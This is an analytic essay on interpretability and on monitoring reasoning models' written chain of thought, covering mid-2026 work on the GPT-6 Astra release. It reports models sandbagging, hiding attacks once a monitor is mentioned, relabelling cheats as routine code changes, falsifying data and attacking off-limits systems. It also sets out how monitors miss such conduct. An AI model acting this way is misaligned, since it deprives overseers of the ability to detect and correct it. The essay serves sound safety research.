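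The delays have therefore become shorter partly because researchers now accept less complete explanations. Another reason is that reasoning models and agents came from new training and new uses of the transformer, so methods built for transformers largely carried over. The two longest delays came when researchers had to build or adopt new methods. Once a method exists, they can apply it to a similar model quickly. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet came out in March 2024, and Anthropic published features it had found inside the model that May.

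Capabilities advance a lot during even the shorter delays. If capability doubles every four months, it grows about 45-fold in 22 months.

### A race, and a change of aims

In April 2025, Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He expected such systems to be highly autonomous and central to the economy and national security, so he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how they work.

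He argues that we should look inside them because deception undermines behavioural tests. He says that asking a model about its intentions is a bit like asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. The answer may be of some use, but nobody should rely on it.

Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would find a wide range of problems in even very advanced models. He would bet strongly on the field having one within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035, possibly well after the systems he was worried about had arrived. He proposed two ways to close the gap. Companies and universities could put more people to work on interpretability, and export controls on chips could give the United States a lead of one or two years over China, part of which it could use to let interpretability catch up. The second proposal works only if the leading companies slow down when they have a lead.

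Anthropic also set itself a nearer goal, which was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Other researchers doubted that speed was the main problem. Lee Sharkey and colleagues published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in January 2025, three months before Amodei's essay. The paper points out that sparse autoencoders fail to reproduce part of a model's activity, and that the features they find may not be the ones the model uses. Researchers also rarely know the right explanation of a large model's behaviour in advance, so they have little to check their explanations against. If these criticisms are right, more people using the same tools will produce more explanations without knowing which to trust.

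Nanda's team at Google DeepMind changed its aims during 2025. In March it reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple probe at recognising harmful requests, and it made research on them a lower priority. In December it proposed what it called a pragmatic vision of interpretability, in which researchers start from a specific safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest method first, even if that only means asking the model or reading its written reasoning. The team proposed this because it had come to doubt that researchers would fully reverse-engineer large models in time, and because models had become capable enough to show worrying behaviour that researchers could study directly.

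Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) also support judging the field by practical results. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, they argue that the field lacks agreed ways to measure success more than it lacks methods. They cite a benchmark on which prompting and extra training often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. They also note that most methods need access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on many of the most powerful models. But they defend exploratory work because later applications often depend on it.

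The pragmatic approach can produce useful tools sooner, but an abrupt change in AI could break them. A probe that detects harmful requests in one model may stop working on the next, and it will be harder to repair if researchers never learned why it worked. The ambitious approach could give them that knowledge, though so far it has explained only a small part of any large model. The J-lens has features of both approaches. It came from a scientific question about how models organise information internally, and Nanda wants to use it to audit Google's Gemini models because it takes few resources and may help.

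In November 2026, the deadline for Anthropic's goal was between a few weeks and just over a year away, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year. The published evidence falls well short of the goal. To measure whether interpretability can detect "most model problems", researchers would need a large, varied set of flawed models and auditors who did not know the flaws. The successes so far are individual cases, many of them with flaws that researchers planted themselves. According to Nanda's commentary, basically no existing interpretability technique can be relied on to help in any given investigation.

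## 2024 to mid-2026: reading what reasoning models write down

While researchers were learning to read models' hidden states, a new kind of model began writing out much of its reasoning. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced the reasoning model o1, which learned through reinforcement learning to break hard steps into easier ones and correct its mistakes. On a 2024 mathematics exam for the best American high school students, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem.

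The readable reasoning was a by-product of this search for better answers. OpenAI immediately saw its value, writing that the text could let developers "read the mind" of the model if it accurately reflected the model's thinking and people could understand it. OpenAI therefore decided not to train o1's reasoning to comply with company policy or users' preferences. It also showed users a summary instead of the raw text.

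### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explained why the reasoning that models write down might be informative and how developers could lose it. Its 41 authors come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations, and include Pachocki, Hubinger, Krakovna, Nanda and Shah.

Their argument starts from the design of the transformer, in which information moves only from lower layers to higher ones while the model works out its next token. If each layer can do one step of a calculation, a model with 50 layers can do at most 50 steps that depend on one another. To use the result in a 51st step, it has to write a token, which goes back in at the first layer. In long reasoning, the text therefore serves as the model's working memory.

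This shows the model must write something, but the words could still be a private code. Korbak and colleagues add that a language model first learns to predict human text, so it tends to use words with their ordinary meanings. They think current models meet both conditions on sufficiently difficult tasks.

On easier tasks, models often write out reasoning that they could have done silently. An observer can still catch misbehaviour by reading it, and models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. But if the model didn't need the text to do the task, innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

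If the argument is right, people could keep reading the reasoning of a much stronger model, even one that appeared suddenly, as long as it kept the same basic design and still used words normally. They would also need very little time (L in the lag calculation would be close to zero), because an automated monitor can read a new model's reasoning on its first day.

The paper's title calls this opportunity "fragile", and the paper lists several ways to lose it. More reinforcement learning could make the text less like ordinary language, since it rewards correct answers however the model reaches them. Developers might train the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, which could make it a less accurate record of the model's decisions. Training only the final answers could also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. A new design could also let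 models reason at length in their hidden states.

Some dangerous acts may also need little reasoning. Even on a hard task, the written reasoning might contain only the harmless part of the model's thinking. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring as one of several layers of safety.

### How much the text reveals

Researchers often test written reasoning by giving a model a hint about the answer and checking whether it mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of the cases where they had influenced its answer. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues had put the figure at 39%. The newer study used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in between. The rate depends on the test, but even in the newer study, DeepSeek-R1 did not acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the influenced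 answers.

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating a model's chain of thought as an explanation of how the model works. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it this way, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

In August 2025, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* argued that the hints in earlier tests had been too easy. If a hint states the answer, a model can use it without any written working. METR gave models a clue with each mathematics question they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some clues had to be worked out. One was an email exchange containing a puzzle, and the answer to the mathematics question was the puzzle's solution plus 4.

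METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without a chain of thought. It found only three in which the text plausibly showed neither the use of the clue nor the steps of the reasoning, and it may have mislabelled them. An automated detector that read the reasoning recognised 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those in which it had not. However, METR tested only clues that models used reliably, and it prompted the models to use them, which may have made the models mention the clues unusually often.

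The two sets of results are compatible because a model may leave out a simple influence on its answer and still write down the steps of a difficult calculation. But METR's finding does not always hold. In October 2026, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* reported cases in which the model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer, but the reasoning did not reveal a key influence.

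A detector this accurate would still be hard to use when misbehaviour is rare, because most of its alarms would be false. Suppose a company runs 100,000 tasks and its model misbehaves in 100 of them. A detector with METR's error rates would catch about 99 of these but also flag about 3,800 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in 39 would be correct. The company could check every alarm, but it could not treat an alarm as proof of misbehaviour.

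### OpenAI's monitorability score

Monitorability is how well an observer can identify properties of a model's behaviour, such as intended harm, from what they can observe. A model's written reasoning can be monitorable without including every step. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. An observer who knows that fact can still follow the calculation. Monitoring fails if the text leaves out something the observer needs, or includes it in a form the observer can't understand.

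OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published in December, describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They are of three types:

- Intervention tests change something, such as adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
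- Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The monitor is itself an AI model. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, state the formula for its score, which OpenAI calls g-mean²:

score = share of real cases flagged × share of other cases not flagged

A monitor that catches 90% of the real cases and correctly passes 80% of the others scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but scores zero, because it passes none of the others. Flagging cases by coin toss scores 0.25, so 0.3 would be poor.

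Intervention tests need an extra calculation, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. OpenAI samples each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. Suppose the model chooses answer C in 24 runs with the hint (80%) and 6 without it (20%). The hint added 60 percentage points, so it must have caused at least 60/80, or 75%, of the C answers in the hinted runs. The score uses this ratio to avoid penalizing a monitor for not flagging answers that the hint did not cause.

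OpenAI found that most of the leading reasoning models it tested were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, reading their reasoning worked much better than watching only their actions and final answers. The models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. But monitorability varied by subject, and it was very low on a test of whether a model changes its judgement to please the user.

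Reinforcement learning did less damage to monitorability than Korbak and colleagues had feared. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. Xiong and colleagues found a similar pattern in two much smaller models, although the result depended on the training data. The average score rose by 0.11 in the first 300 steps and then fell by 0.04 when the models trained only on mathematics problems, but it rose by 0.15 and then by another 0.09 when they trained on a mixture of subjects that included instruction following. Monitorability did not consistently rise or fall with the models' capability.

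One of OpenAI's charts had shown a worrying fall in monitorability late in a training run, on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). In April 2026, Guan and colleagues traced the fall to random noise. The model rarely sandbagged by that stage, but with only 30 samples on each side of the comparison, about half of the interventions that had no effect still seemed to have one. As a result, the score included the monitor's failures to detect something that hadn't happened. After they applied a stricter filter, too few valid cases remained from about step 600 onwards to report a score. Better-behaved models can make monitorability harder to measure, because they provide fewer examples of the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch.

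Increasing model size had a clearer downside. OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of computing power and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a large one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the penalty for choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax". Larger models do more computation for each token, so they can do more reasoning without writing it down. The evidence is limited, because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of them did not fit the trend.

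### Whether models can control what they write

Reasoning text is weaker evidence if a model can easily reshape it. Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability is how often a model can alter its written reasoning as instructed while still doing the task. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a test of this ability. It contains over 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters.

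The 13 models tested rarely succeeded, with scores from 0.1% to 15.4%. They were much better at controlling their final output. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, followed such instructions 61.9% of the time in its final output but only 2.7% in its reasoning. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding the task does not explain the gap.

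Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, but models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Control also fell during reinforcement learning, and one 7-billion-parameter model lost more than 90% of it over a training run. Because these effects can offset the effect of size, developers cannot predict whether the next model will have more control just from knowing that it will be larger.

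OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it did not know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low as models improved. It promised to report the scores for future leading models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, so that a rise would give early warning.

That conclusion was reasonable for the models tested, but the test is only a proxy, since writing in lowercase is very different from leaving out a fact that would worry an observer. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) compared several kinds of control across 12 models. Models that were good at adding things to their reasoning or changing its style tended to be worse at leaving things out. Skill at leaving things out was sometimes associated with lower monitorability, while the other skills were mostly associated with higher.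 An average over all the instructions can therefore hide a change in the kind of control that matters most for safety.

### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the longest chain of sequential computation that a model can perform without passing through a form people can read. Developers can calculate it from the model's design alone, whereas they can measure monitorability and controllability only after they have a model to test.

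Depth here means the number of steps that must happen one after another. A simple operation on two numbers, such as an addition, counts as one step, and operations that can happen at the same time add no extra depth. Adding eight numbers therefore takes three steps: four pairs, then two pairs, then one. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a version of the measure with more specific rules about which parts of a system count as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, describe these rules, and Redwood Research gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

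depth = layers × (4·log₂(width) + log₂(text length) + 17)

Width is how many numbers each hidden state contains, and text length is in tokens. For a width of 4,096 and a text of 32,768 tokens, each layer contributes (4 × 12) + 15 + 17 = 80 steps. The table applies this to 50 layers.

| Design | Total sequential steps | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through the stack | 4,000 | 4,000 |
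| The stack looped four times before each token | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 100 passes with a written token after each | 400,000 | 4,000 |
| 100 passes that hand on hidden states instead of tokens | 400,000 | 400,000 |

The last two designs do the same amount of sequential work. But if the model writes a token after each pass, an observer gets something to read every 4,000 steps. If it hands on only hidden states, the observer has nothing to read until all 400,000 steps are over.

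Ordinary growth in model size has little effect on this number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits of 4,490 steps for Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, so 27 times the parameters came with only 2.6 times the depth. Among open-weight models that write out their reasoning, Redwood Research found none above 17,000 steps. It notes that doubling the depth by looping would equal years of growth at the usual rate.

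Opaque serial depth measures one kind of abrupt change in computation. Developers can calculate it before training, so they could also use it to predict when a planned model will be able to do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

The measure shows how much silent reasoning a design allows, but not how much a model uses. It also assumes that people can read the text. Under Redwood's rules, reinforcement learning could turn the chain of thought into gibberish without changing the depth.

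Early tests of unusual designs suggest that depth alone does not determine monitorability. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) studied models including Ouro, ByteDance's small looped model. One version passes its hidden states through the same 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192 layers. Looped models were not systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. In stress tests, increasing Ouro's loops from four to eight reduced monitorability on three of eight tasks and left it fairly stable on the other five. The models had at most a few billion parameters, so a large commercial model might behave differently.

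*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested another design, which drafts many tokens at once and then revises them. The model was about as monitorable as ordinary Gemma, even though it wrote less reasoning.

### How much models can do without writing

A more direct approach is to stop models from writing any reasoning and see what they can still do. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models this way, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. They used 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects, and made the models answer immediately, without a chain of thought (CoT).

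The results were expressed as a 50% time horizon, as in METR's work. Without chain of thought, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. This no-CoT horizon had doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days).

Some of the human times came from existing data and small trials, but an AI model estimated the rest. To check the result, Ward and colleagues also measured each question by the fewest reasoning tokens o3-mini needed to solve it. GPT-5.5's horizon on this scale was about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days. On both measures, no-CoT capability has doubled roughly every year.

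Models' abilities are growing much more slowly without written reasoning than with it. Ward and colleagues compare their result with an earlier doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could write. If both trends held for four years, the horizon with writing would grow about 256-fold and the horizon without it about 16-fold. Models would then depend increasingly on text for their longest tasks, which would help monitoring.

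But a harmful decision may need only a fixed amount of thought, and a 16-fold increase could be enough to reach it. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might already be enough for a model to decide whether to obey an instruction or to work out whether it is being tested, but probably not for complex long-term planning. Their central projection is about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030, and they expect 25 minutes to make monitoring substantially less reliable.

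These horizons measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning, and models often write it out even when they don't need to. The true limits could also be higher, since reasoning models have little practice at answering immediately. However, some of the questions test memory more than reasoning.

The projections also assume that the yearly doubling continues. If a new design quadrupled the no-CoT horizon in a single release, monitors would face about two years of growth at once. This possibility became more pressing with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

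## September to November 2026: a leading model becomes harder to read in one release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. It also reports that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The release is the closest test so far of whether people can keep interpreting AI systems through a large advance. But the published tests mostly concern written reasoning. OpenAI was still investigating ways to monitor the model's internal activity, so the release reveals little about how well those methods would have worked.

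### Control over written reasoning

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports new results for CoT-Control, the test OpenAI introduced in March. The comparison uses reasoning passages of similar length because long texts are harder to control. The table shows these results and those from two tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). All three models came out in the six months after March 2026.

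| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Control over reasoning (AISI) | – | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on competition mathematics with no written reasoning (AISI) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

Astra had more control on all three of OpenAI's question sets and for all eight types of instruction. One instruction was to alternate between capital and lowercase letters. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing whether to obey and then reasoned normally, whereas Astra obeyed immediately and solved a physics problem that way.

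Another instruction to the models was to think about anything except the question, which was to name an official with a certain nickname. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. Answering required only recalling a fact, so Astra didn't need to write any reasoning, but a person reading the text would have learned nothing about how Astra reached the answer.

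The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that comparing texts of equal length may understate the change. AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than the earlier models, so a thousand tokens may contain more of its reasoning.

The most striking difference is in the last row of the table, where Astra's horizon without written reasoning is 8.6 times as long as Sol's. Ward and colleagues found that this kind of horizon had doubled about once a year, so the increase equals more than three years of growth at that rate. Their central projection did not reach 25 minutes until 2030, but they tested many subjects besides mathematics, so the minutes are not directly comparable.

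AISI warned that its estimate might be too high, because Astra could have seen some of the problems during training. Even if the true figure were half as large, the increase would still equal about two years of growth. In separate tests, OpenAI found that Astra could do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer.

### What monitors saw in ordinary tests

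OpenAI also repeated its monitorability evaluations from December 2025 with three kinds of monitor. One read only the written reasoning, one saw only the model's actions and final answers, and one saw everything. In these tests, nobody asked Astra to hide anything.

The monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI traced most of the difference to Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short or almost empty, and it left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. When the researchers compared longer texts of equal length, much of the difference disappeared.

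It remained on two tests. One gives the model a health question along with a patient's opinion. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read the answers could find some of the evidence that was missing from the reasoning.

This helps explain why the monitor that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol. But in some tests the higher score had a less encouraging cause. In one, both models passed on confidential figures, and Astra's attempts were easier to spot. The monitor that saw everything still generally did worse on Astra, so the clearer answers did not make up for the weaker reasoning.

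Astra's wording also made it harder to interpret. Some coding tasks are impossible to complete honestly, and both models sometimes cheated on them. Sol tended to write openly that it was getting around a restriction, while Astra often described the same step as ordinary reorganisation of the code. OpenAI does not consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that monitorability fell most in tests where the model had something to hide, such as tests of destructive actions. OpenAI's comparison at equal lengths only partly supports this, because the difference persisted for destructive actions but largely disappeared on a test that gives the model a secret harmful task. Much of the decline could come from Astra needing less text, whatever its reasons for leaving particular things out.

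### What happened when researchers asked Astra to hide

OpenAI's strongest evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from adversarial tests, in which researchers tell the model to misbehave and often to hide it. These tests do not show how often the model would try to do so on its own.

In one test of sandbagging, instructions to underperform reduced accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the researchers also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag in secret.

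Part of this weakness existed before Astra. OpenAI also gave the first stage of its regular monitoring system the full record of each attempt, and that stage caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on these questions. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looks the same whether the model made a mistake or chose it on purpose, so a monitor that can't rely on the model's reasoning has little else to use.

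In another test, researchers told Astra to attack a computer system that it was not supposed to touch, because it rarely attacked such systems by itself. When they said nothing about monitoring, the monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When they mentioned that such a monitor existed, Astra wrote much less and the monitor missed many more attacks. This is more worrying than obedience to an instruction to hide, because nobody had asked the model to hide the attacks. But mentioning a monitor had no such effect on the questions about dangerous knowledge.

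Monitors that could see Astra's actions did much better. A monitor with full access caught all of these attacks. In a separate sabotage test, a similar monitor, set to flag anything suspicious, caught nearly all the sabotage. OpenAI's regular system, which has to limit false alarms, sometimes rated Astra's sabotage as less than urgent, so it would not have alerted the security team immediately.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could conceal long reasoning. Researchers gave it mathematics problems to solve secretly while it worked on a programming task. They chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so that it would have to write out its reasoning. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with full access always detected the hidden work. OpenAI infers that Astra cannot hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and that the risk may be largely confined to misbehaviour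 that needs no written reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that this conclusion goes too far. A person planning a revolt could use a notebook that the police will read, as long as they wrote down only harmless things such as train times. Similarly, a model could write out the innocent parts of a harmful plan and work through the revealing parts without writing them out. The mathematics test does not rule this out, because its secret problems had nothing to do with the programming task, so any work on them looked out of place. But a harmful plan might share most of its steps with the model's assigned task.

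### Better behaviour that is harder to confirm

Astra behaved better than Sol on most of OpenAI's tests. The table includes results from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and from AISI. The AISI comparison comes from Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked an off-limits system during very hard security tasks (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
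| Caused unwanted results in simulated office work (OpenAI) | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Severe misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks (OpenAI) | 73 | 34 |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task (Apollo) | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |
| Completed a simulated attack on outside software (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

In the coding comparison, OpenAI judged misbehaviour using a monitor that read the model's written reasoning. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor may have missed more misbehaviour in Astra than in Sol. Astra had 47% as many severe flags as Sol, so the improvement would vanish if the monitor was only 47% as likely to notice a severe case in Astra as in Sol. That large a drop seems unlikely, because many severe actions, such as deleting files, are visible without the reasoning. The results for office work and off-limits systems are stronger evidence because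 they depend on what the models did.

Those results have a different weakness, which is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly did in the blackmail experiment. Apollo found that in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

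AISI's result points the other way. AISI gave the models difficult simulated security tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra often attacked outside software projects that were not part of its task. Clearer instructions made these attacks much rarer. In one comparison, they fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

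Astra's written reasoning was informative in these runs, but people could read it and still be unsure how the model would behave in a real system. In a group of runs likely to produce such attacks, Astra always considered the limits of its task but often went beyond them. It also frequently considered that the environment might be a simulation, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected what the model did.

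OpenAI justified the release by arguing that Astra's better behaviour made up for its lower monitorability. Whether it does depends on the size of both changes, because:

undetected misbehaviour = rate of misbehaviour × share that monitors miss

Suppose that an older model misbehaves in 20 of every 20,000 tasks and monitors miss 5% of these cases, or one. If a new model misbehaves half as often but monitors miss 20% of cases, they miss two in the same number of tasks. The new model would misbehave less but cause twice as much unseen harm, assuming that its misbehaviour is equally serious. OpenAI can use tests to estimate how often Astra misbehaves, but the share of cases that monitors miss is harder to know when a model is less monitorable.

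### The dispute over the looped design

These concerns grew when The Information, a technology news site quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, the looped design introduced earlier. A person familiar with Astra's development said the technique had improved its performance but would make it and similar models reveal less of their thinking. According to the article, this was not necessarily a significant problem with Astra itself, but people inside and outside OpenAI were more worried about what would happen if developers used the technique much more heavily.

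Pachocki responded within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If he is right, Astra uses little looping. In the earlier example of a model with 50 layers, one pass took about 4,000 sequential steps. Doubling that gives about 8,000, whereas passing on hidden states 100 times before writing would take about 400,000.

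Outsiders cannot check his statement, because OpenAI has not published the depth of GPT-4, a model from 2023. The statement also doesn't show how Astra's depth compares with that of Sol, its immediate predecessor. If Sol was shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be more than twice as deep as Sol.

Some researchers thought from the start that the alarm was excessive. One, who posts under the name xuan, pointed out that looping does not remove written reasoning but only lets a model do more work before each token, much as extra layers would. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka has also argued that looping does not itself suppress written reasoning. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that small looped models were not consistently less monitorable than ordinary ones. But a model that can do more work before each token has less need to write out its reasoning. Xuan accepted this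 in principle and said that a model making something like 100 passes before each token would be much more concerning.

Pachocki's statement changed some critics' minds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, first called the news "very bad if true" and later said the increase in hidden computation seemed minor. Nanda was not too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but he feared a gradual increase to many more loops.

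Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was also mainly worried about later models. He thought chain-of-thought monitoring would probably become useless if developers extended the design until models reasoned almost entirely in hidden states. He had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, and Greenblatt thought they would have understood much less without it.

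The dispute then moved to whether looping had caused the decline in Astra. OpenAI was "quite confident" that design changes did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It was also fairly confident that it had not directly rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning to any significant extent. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability and then working at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in the model's intelligence.

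*Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that explanation. Judging by Astra's general abilities, the commentary's author would have expected a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning, far below AISI's estimate of 30.9. The commentary suggests several possible causes besides looping, including that OpenAI accidentally put pressure on the written reasoning, or that the training data included more text about how AI companies monitor written reasoning. It argues that the situation is worse if OpenAI is right that greater intelligence was the whole cause, because a company can reverse a training mistake but cannot easily avoid an effect of capability while making models more capable.

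### Pachocki's explanation

On 6 September, three days after the release, Pachocki published *An Alien Mind*. He describes large training runs as experiments whose outcomes sometimes surprise OpenAI. After each one, researchers have to work out what the new model can do and how it will behave. When he writes that results become harder to interpret, he means this work as well as the analysis of neurons and circuits.

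He gives two reasons this is getting harder. First, current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure, so test scores give a distorted picture. Second, AI systems have a different mix of strengths from people, and as a system overtakes people in more areas, comparing it with human experts is less informative about its overall ability.

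Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model, but Pachocki compares this to neuroscience, where knowledge of particular mechanisms does not explain everything a brain does. He also considers it unlikely that anyone will soon have a good theory of how models carry what they learned in training into new situations. OpenAI therefore has to observe how its models behave and reason in such situations, and its main way of doing so has been to monitor the chain of thought. Pachocki gives three reasons why this is becoming less reliable:

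- Reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of these during training, which blurs the line between them and the reasoning it tries to leave alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and changing it.
- Better pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) makes models much more capable without any written reasoning.

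None of these requires a new design, and all of them could have built up over several generations of models. Gradual progress can therefore also reduce what people can read.

AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, which does not seem especially alien despite the essay's title. However, more of its phrases had unclear meanings than in earlier models, and there were early signs that it became harder to read over long tasks. Monitors lost information mainly because Astra wrote less and had more control over what it wrote. Alex Mallen, another critic of the looped design quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, warned that if future models could reason privately for any length of time, they would probably learn stranger concepts that people fundamentally do not understand.

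### Better prediction and silent reasoning

Pachocki's third reason relies on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes a later post in which Pachocki gave several models' log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test set. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce important new results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Small improvements in prediction came with large gains in ability. Pachocki said it had not been obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level.

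A December blog post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), collected evidence that models with lower perplexity can consistently do more without written reasoning. One likely explanation is that people often leave out steps when they write. If a textbook goes straight from an equation to its solution, a model can predict the solution well only by doing the missing steps silently. Training for better prediction would then reward silent reasoning, even though no developer asked for it.

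The problem is hard to avoid because lowering perplexity is close to the whole purpose of pretraining. Developers can't give that up as they could remove a loop. A loop might add to the effect of lower perplexity. Draganover argues that design changes can increase silent reasoning beyond what better prediction produces.

### OpenAI's study of 10 November

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-authored, examined these influences more systematically. It used no-CoT capability and CoT controllability as proxies for monitorability. A rise in either is a bad sign, because the model then has less need to write out its reasoning or more control over what it writes.

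| Influence | Effect that OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lower perplexity improves reasoning without text |
| Architecture (the model's design) | Some changes improve reasoning without text |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over written reasoning |
| Training on text that AI models wrote | Can increase control over written reasoning |

OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. This is a stronger claim than it made in March, when it considered controllability then unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring.

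The finding about architecture also complicates OpenAI's earlier account of Astra. OpenAI had said that architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But it also found that this control rose together with the ability to do without written reasoning, a link Korbak also reported across several generations of models. Some architectural changes improve that ability.

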